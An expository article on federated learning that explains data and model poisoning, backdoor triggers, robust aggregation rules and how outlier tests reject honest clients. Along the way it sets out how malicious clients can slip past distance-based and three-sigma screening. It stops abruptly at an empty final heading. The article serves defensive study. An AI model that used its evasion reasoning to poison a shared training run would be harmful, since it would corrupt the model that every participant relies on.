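# Statistical Screening of Client Updates in Federated Learning and the Control of False Rejections

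## Federated training and what it means to reject a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the basic algorithm, with mobile phones in mind. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

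Because the server never sees the clients' data, it must either trust their updates or test them. A server that tests updates will sometimes reject an honest client. This can happen because it tests the same client many times, because it is wrong about what honest updates look like, or because the standard of comparison changes while the model is still training.

### One round of federated averaging

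Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). It picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends $w_t$ to each of them. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. Starting from $w_t$, it runs gradient descent, a series of small steps that each lower the model's error on those examples, and ends at a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then averages:

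$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

A client with twice as many examples gets twice the weight. The server sends out $w_{t+1}$ and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and three clients hold equally many examples. If they send updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, the parameter moves by their average, 0.10. If the third client sends −3.22 instead, the average becomes (0.10 + 0.12 − 3.22)/3 = −1.00, so the parameter moves ten times as far, in the opposite direction. The third client can make the average equal any value $U$ by sending $3U - 0.22$.

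Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one client with a nonzero weight can force the result to be any vector it chooses. A small weight does not prevent this, since the client can send a proportionally larger update. The client needs to know the other updates to hit an exact target, as Blanchard and colleagues assume it does, but not to wreck the average. The median of the three numbers above would have stayed at 0.10. Robust aggregation uses the same idea, with the server combining updates by a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far.

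The theorem describes a worst case, and plain averaging has done better in practice than the theorem suggests. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that many studies let the attacker control 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. The paper tested plain averaging with far fewer malicious clients. When 0.1% of clients trained on poisoned data, accuracy on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. When 0.01% of clients manipulated their updates directly, it fell to 73.4%. The paper called this "highly robust". That seems too strong for a loss of ten points caused by one client in ten thousand, but training did converge, and simple server defences, such as a cap on the length of each update, reduced the loss to under one point in most settings.

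### What a bad update can be

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and lets the training run as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training or the finished update. Flipping the sign of every number in the update is a crude but workable way to do this. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds hybrid attacks that combine data and model poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data reach the server only through the update they produce.

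Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor makes the model give wrong answers only on inputs the attacker chooses. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) describes the usual form of backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and relabels them, and the trained model then gives the attacker's label to any image containing the trigger. Some backdoors need no patch. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies all green cars as birds and everything else correctly.

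Faulty updates can also occur without an attack. A bug in a phone's software may invert the pixels of every image, a cheap camera may blur them, a user may tap the wrong label, or the network may garble the update. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an untargeted attack and an arbitrary system failure are equivalent for the purpose of detection. The literature calls both Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything. An honest client is one that follows the protocol, whatever its data. The client with the blurry camera is therefore honest, and rejecting its update is a false rejection, even if the model would be no worse without it.

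The server usually sees the clients' updates and some protocol-level metadata, but none of the raw data (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*). It can measure an update's length, its direction, how its size is spread over the layers of the network and its distance from the other updates in the round. If clients keep stable identifiers, the server can also compare an update with the same client's earlier ones. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, prevents almost all of this.

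Some defences give the server a small clean dataset of its own. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a theoretical and experimental study of backdoors, assumes a set of perhaps 1–4% of the total data, because a server with much more could train the model alone. Such a set is of limited use against backdoors, which barely change accuracy on ordinary data. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 95.08% on normal test images while the backdoor worked on 94.69% of images containing the trigger.

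The standard threat model is an attacker who controls some of the clients, reads the model whenever the server broadcasts it, can coordinate the clients under its control and may change tactics from round to round. The malicious clients are almost always assumed to be a minority, at most $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ of the $n$ clients. Without a trusted reference, the server can only compare clients with one another, and if most of them were malicious, the honest ones would be the outliers.

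### Who takes part, and how often

Federated learning comes in two main settings, and they differ in how many times a server will test the same client.

In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, usually no more than a hundred of them according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). They are almost always available, the server can identify each one, and most take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, and a new sample is drawn each round. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 selected per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds until the model converges.

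Phones and hospitals can face very different numbers of tests. If a server picks 1,000 phones from a pool of 100 million in each of 1,000 rounds, it fills one million places, or one for every hundred phones. Most phones never take part, and nearly all of those that do take part only once. A hospital in a consortium that trains for 500 rounds faces 500 tests. Simulations often fall between the two. Subramanian and colleagues used 100 clients and drew ten per round for 200 rounds, so the average client was drawn about 20 times.

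The settings also differ in how much harm one bad client can do. Avent and colleagues observe that an adversary who controls a single client may be insignificant among millions of phones but have an enormous impact among a few organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such an adversary is unlikely among organisations, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns the damage and the second its probability. Even without an attacker, faulty software in a hospital can produce bad updates.

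A server that scores a client over time also has to know which updates came from that client. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates*, object that keeping this record exposes clients to attempts to infer their data, and they designed their method to work without it. In the cross-device setting, Avent and colleagues assume that the server has no client identifiers.

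### Honesty as a null hypothesis

Deciding whether to reject a client is a statistical test. The null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the evidence speaks against it, is

$$H_0: \text{client } k \text{ is honest.}$$

The server scores how unusual a client's update is compared with some reference, for example by its distance from the average of the round, and rejects the update if the score exceeds a threshold. Rejecting an honest client is a false rejection (a type I error in statistics, a false positive in most of the security literature), and accepting a malicious one is a missed detection, or type II error. With a given score, raising the threshold produces fewer false rejections but more missed detections. Reducing both requires a score that better separates honest clients from malicious ones.

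The harm from a missed detection depends on the attack. One phone among a thousand that sends noise once does little harm, but Avent and colleagues report that a single poisoned update may be enough to plant a backdoor.

The harm from a false rejection is easier to overlook. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) treats false positives as less critical in practice so long as honest clients are the majority. That is reasonable if the server rejects honest updates at random, because the remaining clients hold similar data and the model is barely affected. It is less reasonable if the server keeps rejecting the same clients. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' runs, the server rejected five particular honest clients in 83% of their appearances, against 19% for the others, yet overall accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 95.26%. Accuracy on the whole test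 set is a poor measure of how well the model serves those five. Avent and colleagues had warned that a long tail of users with uncommon data may look like noise to the server.

False rejections are not rare. Subramanian and colleagues measured them for their own defence, FedMAST, and for three older ones under several backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The older defences are MultiKrum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours; AlignIns, which inspects the direction of updates; and FLAME, which clusters updates, clips their length and adds noise.

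| Defence | Attacks tested | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 1 | 50.8% | 57.0% |
| AlignIns | 3 | 51.8–65.2% | 18.9–53.8% |
| FLAME | 3 | 18.1–26.2% | 15.8–50.3% |
| FedMAST | 6 | 4.2–23.8% | 0–7.7% |

In the MultiKrum row, the server accepted 57% of the malicious updates and only 49% of the honest ones on this attack. FedMAST's own designers ran the comparison, and they gave their method a history of 50 attack-free rounds to start from, which may partly explain the gap between the last row and the rest.

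Rejection rates can be much lower in milder conditions. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 12 clients and 80 rounds in which, with no attacker present, the server rejected 2.5% of updates and reduced the weight of another 6.1%.

### Discarding, banning and two error rates

"Rejecting a client" can mean discarding its update or banning the client. If the server discards an update, it leaves that update out of one round, but the client may take part again the next time the server selects it. Banning excludes the client from all later rounds.

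Some responses are gentler than rejection, such as the reduced weights just mentioned. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) tracks each client's training error over the rounds and limits the influence of suspicious clients without excluding any. In *FedSurrogate* (2026), the server replaces only the suspicious layers of an update with those of the most similar trusted client. In Li and colleagues' blunter method, the server drops every update of a round, including honest ones, if their combined direction differs by 90 degrees or more from the trend of earlier rounds.

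A ban works only if the server can recognise the client when it comes back. Where anyone may join under a new name, a banned attacker can rejoin. Bans are easiest to enforce when the clients are institutions such as hospitals, which can't return under a new name, but a mistaken ban also does the most harm there because the training run loses the data of the hospital's patients.

Two error rates go with these two actions. The per-round false rejection rate is the probability that the server rejects an honest client's update in a given round:

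$$p_{k,t} = P(\text{server rejects } k \text{ in round } t \mid k \text{ is honest}).$$

The lifetime false rejection rate is the probability that it does so at least once during the whole training run:

$$L_k = P(\text{server rejects } k \text{ in at least one round} \mid k \text{ is honest}).$$

For a phone that takes part once, $p_{k,t}$ and $L_k$ are equal. For a hospital that takes part in every round, $L_k$ can only grow over time, and it can be large even when every $p_{k,t}$ is small. If the server bans a client at its first rejection, $L_k$ is the probability that an honest client is expelled. If the server only discards the rejected update, the expected number of lost updates is more informative than $L_k$, since losing one update in 500 does little harm. This expected number is the sum of the $p_{k,t}$ over the rounds in which the client takes part.

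The percentages in the table are per-round rates averaged over rounds and clients, which can hide large differences between clients. Across their six experiments, Subramanian and colleagues found an overall rate of 13.5% for FedMAST. Five clients made up 6.5% of the honest appearances but received 33.2% of the false rejections, a rate of 69.2%. The rate for everyone else works out at a little under 10%. At 69.2%, an honest client that appears 20 times loses about 14 of its updates, and a server that banned clients at their first rejection would almost certainly have expelled it early on.

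To calculate any of these rates in advance, the server needs to know how honest updates behave. The simple tests all assume that in each round the updates of honest clients are independent draws from one probability distribution, centred on the gradient that the whole data set would give. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and justify it by having every machine draw its examples uniformly at random, which the operator of a single data centre can arrange. Under this assumption the server, which cannot determine whether a client is honest, can instead test whether the client's update looks like a draw from the same distribution as the others.

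The replacement fails on real federated data because, as McMahan and colleagues noted from the start, the data on a phone reflects one user's habits and may not represent the population. An honest client with unusual data can therefore fail the second question even though the answer to the first is yes. *FedSurrogate* attributes the high false positive rates of existing detectors to such cases.

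## Robust aggregation and the honest updates it discards

Robust aggregation lets a server limit the damage from bad updates without deciding which clients are honest. However, most robust rules require the server to specify in advance how many malicious clients it expects, a number the literature calls $f$. Here, $b$ is the actual number of malicious clients, which the server doesn't know.

### The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum

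In a given round $n$ clients send updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a long list of numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes each position in the list separately and returns the median of the $n$ values there. The trimmed mean also works position by position. The server sorts the $n$ values, deletes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$[\mathrm{TM}_f]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),j},$$

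where $x_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value in position $j$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules for machines whose data all come from one distribution. Both work as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious and, for the trimmed mean, $f$ is at least $b$.

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

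$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^n \lVert x_k - z \rVert .$$

Every update pulls equally hard on this point, however far away it is, so a client gains no extra influence by sending a much longer vector. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) used this point to build a training method that works even when just under half of the machines are malicious. With $q$ malicious machines out of $m$, the method requires $2(1+\epsilon)q \le m$ for some small $\epsilon > 0$.

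Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks one client's update and throws away the others. It gives each update a score, the average squared distance to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(x_k) = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert x_k - x_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n-f$ updates closest to $x_k$, including $x_k$ itself. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. This is the version in Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The original counts $n-f-2$ neighbours and needs $n > 2f+2$.

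Suppose five clients send the numbers 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.17 and −3.22, and the server sets $f = 1$. The median and the geometric median are both 0.10. The trimmed mean drops −3.22 and 0.17 and also gives 0.10. Krum returns 0.12. Multi-Krum with $m = 4$ drops only −3.22 and returns 0.1175, the average of the four honest updates. If the fifth client is also honest and sends 0.09, Multi-Krum still has to drop one update. It drops 0.17 and returns 0.0975, although the average of all five is 0.112.

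These rules remain in use, usually with additions. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but according to Bareilles and colleagues, nobody had proved it robust before their February 2026 paper. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, point out that robust methods have often depended on shortening long updates before aggregation for their practical success. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue for repairing the old rules. In their scheme, the server finds the update farthest from the round's extreme values, adds several copies of it to the set of updates, and then applies the trimmed mean or the median. They report that it outperforms existing methods on six datasets and against 12 attacks. The copies make the set more uniform, but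 they also count one typical client several times, which can't help the clients who differ from it.

### Rejection by quota

With 20 clients and $f = 4$, a server that uses the trimmed mean sorts the 20 values in each coordinate, deletes the four largest and the four smallest, and averages the remaining 12. It deletes eight values even if all 20 clients are honest and their values lie so close together that no statistical test would flag any of them as unusual. An honest client therefore loses 40% of its coordinates on average. A client near the middle loses fewer, while a client whose data always push some coordinate the same way may lose that coordinate in every round.

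Multi-Krum discards whole updates, so the definitions of false rejection apply to it without modification. With $n = 20$ and $m = n - f = 16$, it discards four updates per round. If nobody attacks, the per-round false rejection rate, averaged over clients, is exactly 20%. The discards fall mostly on clients with unusual data, because the score measures an update's distance from the others. If they fell on clients at random instead, each client would have an 89% chance of at least one rejection within ten rounds and would lose about 100 updates over 500 rounds.

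A better score can do little here. Suppose one of the 20 clients is malicious and the scores rank it last. The server discards its update along with three of the 19 honest ones, a false rejection rate of 16%. In general, even with a perfect ranking, the server discards $n - m - b$ honest updates whenever that number is positive, and the only way to lower it is to raise $m$. The experiment by Subramanian and colleagues seems to show this. Their server, using Multi-Krum, rejected roughly half of the honest updates and somewhat fewer of the malicious ones, much as one would expect if it kept about half of the updates in each round regardless of how many were malicious.

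With 20 clients, Krum discards 19 of the 20 updates. The coordinate-wise median discards 18 of the 20 values in each coordinate and averages the middle two. It has no $f$ to set because it always discards as many values as trimming allows. Unlike these rules, the geometric median discards no updates and only limits each client's influence.

Deleting 40% of the values often does little harm. If the honest updates are draws from one symmetric distribution, the deleted high values balance the deleted low ones, and the trimmed mean stays close to the ordinary mean. The loss becomes serious when the honest clients differ systematically.

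### What a wrong f costs

To compare rules, theorists use a coefficient $\kappa$. An aggregation rule $A$ has coefficient $\kappa$ against $f$ malicious clients if, for every possible set of inputs and every subset $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

$$\lVert A(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The left side is the squared error and the sum on the right measures how much the clients in $S$ differ among themselves. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know which $n-f$ clients are the honest ones.

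This requirement can cause error even when nobody attacks. Suppose four of 20 honest hospitals send the value 1 and the other 16 send 0. Any rule that tolerates $f = 4$ must allow for the four being malicious. The other 16 agree exactly, so the right side is zero for them, and the rule has to return 0. The true average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The variance of the 20 values is 0.16, so the coefficient is at least 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

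The same calculation with $b$ malicious clients, who imitate the honest majority and send 0, gives

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-b-f} .$$

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove this bound for every rule that tolerates $f$ malicious clients, provided $b \le f < n/2$. They also construct a variant of Krum that comes within a factor of 84 of the bound. Because that gap is wide, the theory predicts how the error grows with $f$ much better than it predicts the error's size.

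Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already studied the case without malicious clients. They proved that the worst-case error then rises with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. Their bound for the trimmed mean, as Chen and colleagues restate it, is $f/(n-f)$. It equals the lower bound, so without an attack no rule with the same tolerance has a better worst case. For 20 clients and $f = 4$, the published formulas give these guarantees:

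| Rule | Discarded per round | $\kappa$ at most, 4 malicious | $\kappa$ at most, none malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 8 of 20 values per coordinate | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 18 of 20 values per coordinate | 7.1 | 0.82 |
| Geometric median | none | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 19 of 20 updates | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 16$ | 4 of 20 updates | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The Krum and Multi-Krum figures for four malicious clients come from Bareilles and colleagues, and the Multi-Krum figure for no malicious clients carries over from their work. These figures are upper limits on the worst case, so a higher number can mean that a rule is worse or that its analysis is less exact. They don't account for Multi-Krum's popularity, for instance.

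Errors in each round carry over into the finished model. Chen and colleagues assume that the honest clients' losses are smooth and bounded below, that the honest gradients differ from their average by at most $G^2$ in mean square, and that every client takes part in every round. They construct problems in which the squared gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, averages at least $fG^2/(n-b-f)$ over a long run unless the model never moves. Neither more rounds nor a different step size removes this floor. It disappears if $G = 0$, meaning the honest clients all have the same gradient. Yang and colleagues proved similar limits for gradient descent without attackers.

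Setting $f$ too low is worse. If five clients send enormous positive values and the server deletes only the four largest, the fifth value enters the average. Chen and colleagues show that training can then diverge from any starting point with any constant step size.

They tested both errors on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, a small image network (ResNet-20) and the trimmed mean. Every client received the same number of pictures, but the mix of classes differed between clients, only slightly in some runs and strongly in others. In half of the runs four clients sent random noise. Test accuracies in per cent were:

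| Assumed $f$ | No attack, very different data | No attack, similar data | 4 malicious, very different data | 4 malicious, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With ten classes, guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. When the clients' data are similar, the cautious setting $f = 7$ lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points without an attack and protects against up to seven attackers. When the data are very different, the same setting lowers accuracy by 22 points, and even $f = 2$ lowers it by 12.6. With very different data and $f = 4$, the model did better with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), probably because much of what the server deleted was noise. Without an attack, the server deleted eight of the 16 honest values in each coordinate. With four attackers,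 it deleted about four noise values and only about four of the 12 honest ones.

Random noise is about the easiest attack to trim away, so the two right-hand columns probably make the trimmed mean look better than it is. The no-attack columns, which measure the harm to honest clients, don't have this problem.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

All these guarantees require that malicious clients send only a minority of the updates the rule receives. If the server samples clients, malicious clients can make up the majority in a round even when they are a minority of the population.

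Suppose 30 of 150 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round. The average round contains two malicious clients. The probability that six or more of the ten are malicious is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{120}{10-k}}{\binom{150}{10}} \approx 0.0047 ,$$

or about one round in 213. Over 500 rounds the probability of at least one such round is $1 - (1-0.0047)^{500} \approx 0.90$, and the expected number is between two and three. In those rounds the attackers can choose the result of the trimmed mean or the median. The model may recover afterwards, but the convergence theorems no longer apply. If the server draws 30 clients per round instead of ten, the probability of a malicious majority at any time in the 500 rounds falls to about 0.2%.

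Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tried this population of 150 on handwritten characters for 500 rounds and found that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. They also derived a sample size that is sufficient for $T$ rounds with probability $p$:

$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D\!\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{b}{n}\right)} + 2 ,$$

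rounded up, where $b/n$ is the malicious share of the whole population and $D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$ measures how far apart two proportions are. For 500 rounds, 99% confidence and 20% malicious clients this comes to 57. For 10% it comes to 26. The number of rounds enters only through its logarithm, so a run ten times as long needs only a few more clients per round.

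Robust aggregation also discards honest updates, because the server must choose $f$, the number of malicious clients it assumes per round, for the round with the most malicious clients and then apply it in every round. For a sample of 26 clients from a population with 10% malicious clients, Allouah and colleagues calculated that the server should assume 11 malicious clients per round, although the average round contains 2.6. A plain trimmed mean with that setting deletes 22 of 26 values in every coordinate. Their experiments reduced this loss by first replacing each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, so that the deleted values still shared information with the kept ones.

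This problem may hardly arise among phones. If one phone in a thousand is malicious, which is near the upper end of what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, a sample of 1,000 contains one malicious phone on average, and a malicious majority is practically impossible. The danger is greatest when small samples are drawn from populations with many attackers, as they often are in simulations.

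### Aggregation without accusation

There are good reasons to accept the quota. A server that uses a median keeps no record and bans no one, so it can't expel an honest hospital by mistake, and an honest client whose values are discarded in one round starts the next on equal terms. The server also needs no client identifiers, so these rules can be used with phones. If the honest clients' data are similar, the discarded values come from different clients each round and the model loses little.

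When data are dissimilar, however, the same clients' updates are discarded every time. In the example of the 20 hospitals, the four that send 1 have no influence on the result in the first round or the five hundredth. As long as their updates keep that pattern, the effect on the model is the same as if they had been banned. Allouah and colleagues concede in their impact statement that the filtering "may inadvertently discard minority perspectives". Their error bound contains a term that does not shrink with the number of rounds. It grows with $\sigma^2/K + \zeta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in the gradients, $K$ the number of local training steps and $\zeta^2$ the difference between honest clients. More local steps reduce $\sigma^2/K$ but not $\zeta^2$.

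Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* that even unlimited local data does not bring the error to zero, because the server cannot tell an honest client with different data from an adversary. They propose changing the model instead of the aggregation rule. Clients train most of the network together, with robust aggregation, and each keeps its own final layer. The private layers can then absorb differences between clients, and the bound for the shared part no longer contains a permanent term for heterogeneity. The proof assumes that one shared network suits every client and that each client fits its final layer perfectly. If hospitals differ in ways that a final layer cannot express, some of the bias should return.

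The plain average can be a better choice than robust aggregation against weak attacks. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who only swap the labels of their training examples. Such an attacker still computes an ordinary update from real inputs, which limits how far it can move the average. The paper proves that if the clients' data differ enough, averaging all updates gives a smaller worst-case error than the leading robust rules, which it calls "too conservative" for this attack. The result does not extend to clients that can send arbitrary vectors.

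A server that could identify the malicious clients would avoid the dilemma, because it could remove them and take the ordinary average of the remaining updates. But it would have to identify them from their updates, and it would wrongly flag some honest clients.

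## Scoring updates within one round and setting a threshold

To pick out malicious clients, the server needs a score, which determines the attacks it can detect, and a threshold, which determines how often it rejects honest clients. For most published methods, nobody can state that rejection rate in advance.

### What each score misses

The simplest score is the length of the update. It can be used to detect what *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) calls the Scaling attack, in which a malicious client multiplies its poisoned update by a large factor so that averaging doesn't dilute it. A client that flips the sign of every number in its update goes undetected, because this leaves the length unchanged.

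Distance from a robust centre, such as the coordinate-wise median of the round, can catch the flipped update too. *TinyGuard* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation, in which the server reduces each update to a short list of summary statistics and measures distances between those lists. In large models, though, plain distance can miss malicious updates. Suppose an update has 10,000 coordinates and each honest client differs from the centre by independent noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Honest updates then lie about 100 from the centre, give or take 0.7. A malicious client can send the centre plus a shift of length 99 in any direction and still score lower than most honest clients.

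Such distances compare clients with one another, so they need an honest majority. In FLTrust the standard of comparison comes from outside. The server collects a small clean "root" dataset and trains on it in each round as a client would, which gives an update $\Delta_0$. The trust score of client $k$ is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

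$$\mathrm{TS}_k = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server rescales each update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores. With fewer than 100 root examples and 60% of the clients malicious and colluding, Cao and colleagues reached an error rate of 4% on a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which matched plain averaging without an attack.

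FLTrust discards any update at more than 90 degrees to $\Delta_0$ by giving it zero weight. It has no stated rate of discarding honest clients' updates. If a client's data had nothing in common with the root data, its update would point in an unrelated direction, and the server would discard it about half the time. Cao and colleagues found that the method works well if the root data do not diverge too much from the overall training data. Meeting that condition protects typical clients but gives little assurance that the server will keep an unusual client's update.

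*MANDERA* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports much worse results for FLTrust. When 30 of 100 clients sent Gaussian noise, accuracy on MNIST fell to 12%, close to guessing. This is surprising, because a random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to $\Delta_0$ and should get a trust score near zero. The experiment used batches of only ten images, so perhaps the honest updates were noisy enough to get low trust scores as well.

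Their own method, MANDERA, replaces gradient values with ranks. In one of their networks, the coordinates of the gradients ranged in scale from $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$, so a few large coordinates would dominate any distance between updates. MANDERA ranks the clients separately in each coordinate, then computes the mean and standard deviation of each client's ranks across coordinates. Suppose 30 of 100 clients send noise much larger than the honest updates. In each coordinate, they take roughly the 15 highest and 15 lowest ranks. Every client then has a mean rank of about 50.5, but the standard deviation is about 43 for the malicious clients and 20 for the honest ones. The weakness of ranks is that they ignore size, so a client that sends enormous values in a handful of coordinates and ordinary values everywhere else hardly changes its mean rank or standard deviation.

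A server with its own data can also test what an update does to the model. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta that scores each update by how much it is expected to lower the loss, taking its length into account, and averages a fixed number of the best, so it has a quota, as robust aggregation does. They also describe a method in which the server groups the clients and rejects any group whose update clearly lowers accuracy on a validation set. Scores of this kind miss backdoors, and they penalise honest clients whose types of patients or handwriting are missing from the server's dataset.

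### The three-sigma rule and masking

Suppose the scores of honest clients follow a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the server knows. If it rejects every score above $\mu + 3\sigma$, the per-round false rejection rate is 0.00135. With 100 honest clients and independent scores, the probability of at least one false rejection in a round is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{100} \approx 0.126 .$$

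The server wrongly rejects at least one client in about one round in eight. This probability is the familywise error rate, which grows with the number of clients unless the server raises the threshold.

In practice the server doesn't know $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and estimates them from the scores it is testing. With ten clients this disables the rule completely. Let nine clients score 0 and the tenth score $M$. The mean is $0.1M$ and the sample standard deviation is $M/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316M$, so the tenth client lies

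$$\frac{0.9M}{0.316M} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.85$$

standard deviations above the mean. $M$ cancels out, so a score of a billion is no more suspicious than a score of 5. No other arrangement of ten scores does better. If one score lies $z$ above the mean, the other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $-z$, and their squares then sum to at least $z^2/(n-1)$. This gives

$$(n-1)s^2 \ge z^2 + \frac{z^2}{n-1}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{z}{s} \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n} .$$

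For $n = 10$ the limit is 2.85, so the three-sigma rule can never reject an update, and its false rejection rate and power are both zero.

Statisticians call this effect masking: an outlier inflates the spread that the server uses to judge it. Several outliers mask one another even better. If $k$ of $n$ clients share the same extreme score and the rest score 0, each of the $k$ lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{nk}}$$

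standard deviations above the mean. Two malicious clients out of 20 reach 2.92, and ten out of 100 reach 2.98. Both groups escape the rule, however extreme their updates are.

The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median $m$ and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances $|s_j - m|$. For normal scores the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as $\sigma$. Suppose ten clients have scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. The median is 1.0, the MAD is 0.1 and the scaled MAD is 0.148. The extreme client is about 330 scaled MADs above the median, while the highest honest client is 1.3 above it on the same scale. With the mean and standard deviation, the extreme client would again be only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

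If the scores are normal and there are many clients, a threshold of three scaled MADs has the same false rejection rate as the three-sigma rule, 0.00135. With ten clients the rate is higher, because the MAD of ten numbers is a noisy estimate. Omitting the scaling factor also raises the rate. *TinyGuard* uses the unscaled MAD and sets its threshold at the median of the standardised scores plus $\lambda$ times their MAD. This threshold always equals $\lambda$, although the paper describes it as adaptive, because standardised scores always have a median of 0 and a MAD of 1. With $\lambda = 3$ the threshold is 2.02 standard deviations above the centre, and under normality the server would reject 2.2% of honest updates. With 100 clients it would reject at least one honest client in 89% of rounds.

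Removing the masking can also lead the server to reject honest minorities. If four of 20 hospitals have the same unusual score, they lie at most 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the three-sigma rule never rejects them. But if the other 16 scores are close together, the MAD is small and the server rejects all four hospitals in every round, whether they are malicious or treat different patients.

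### Clusters and clean rounds

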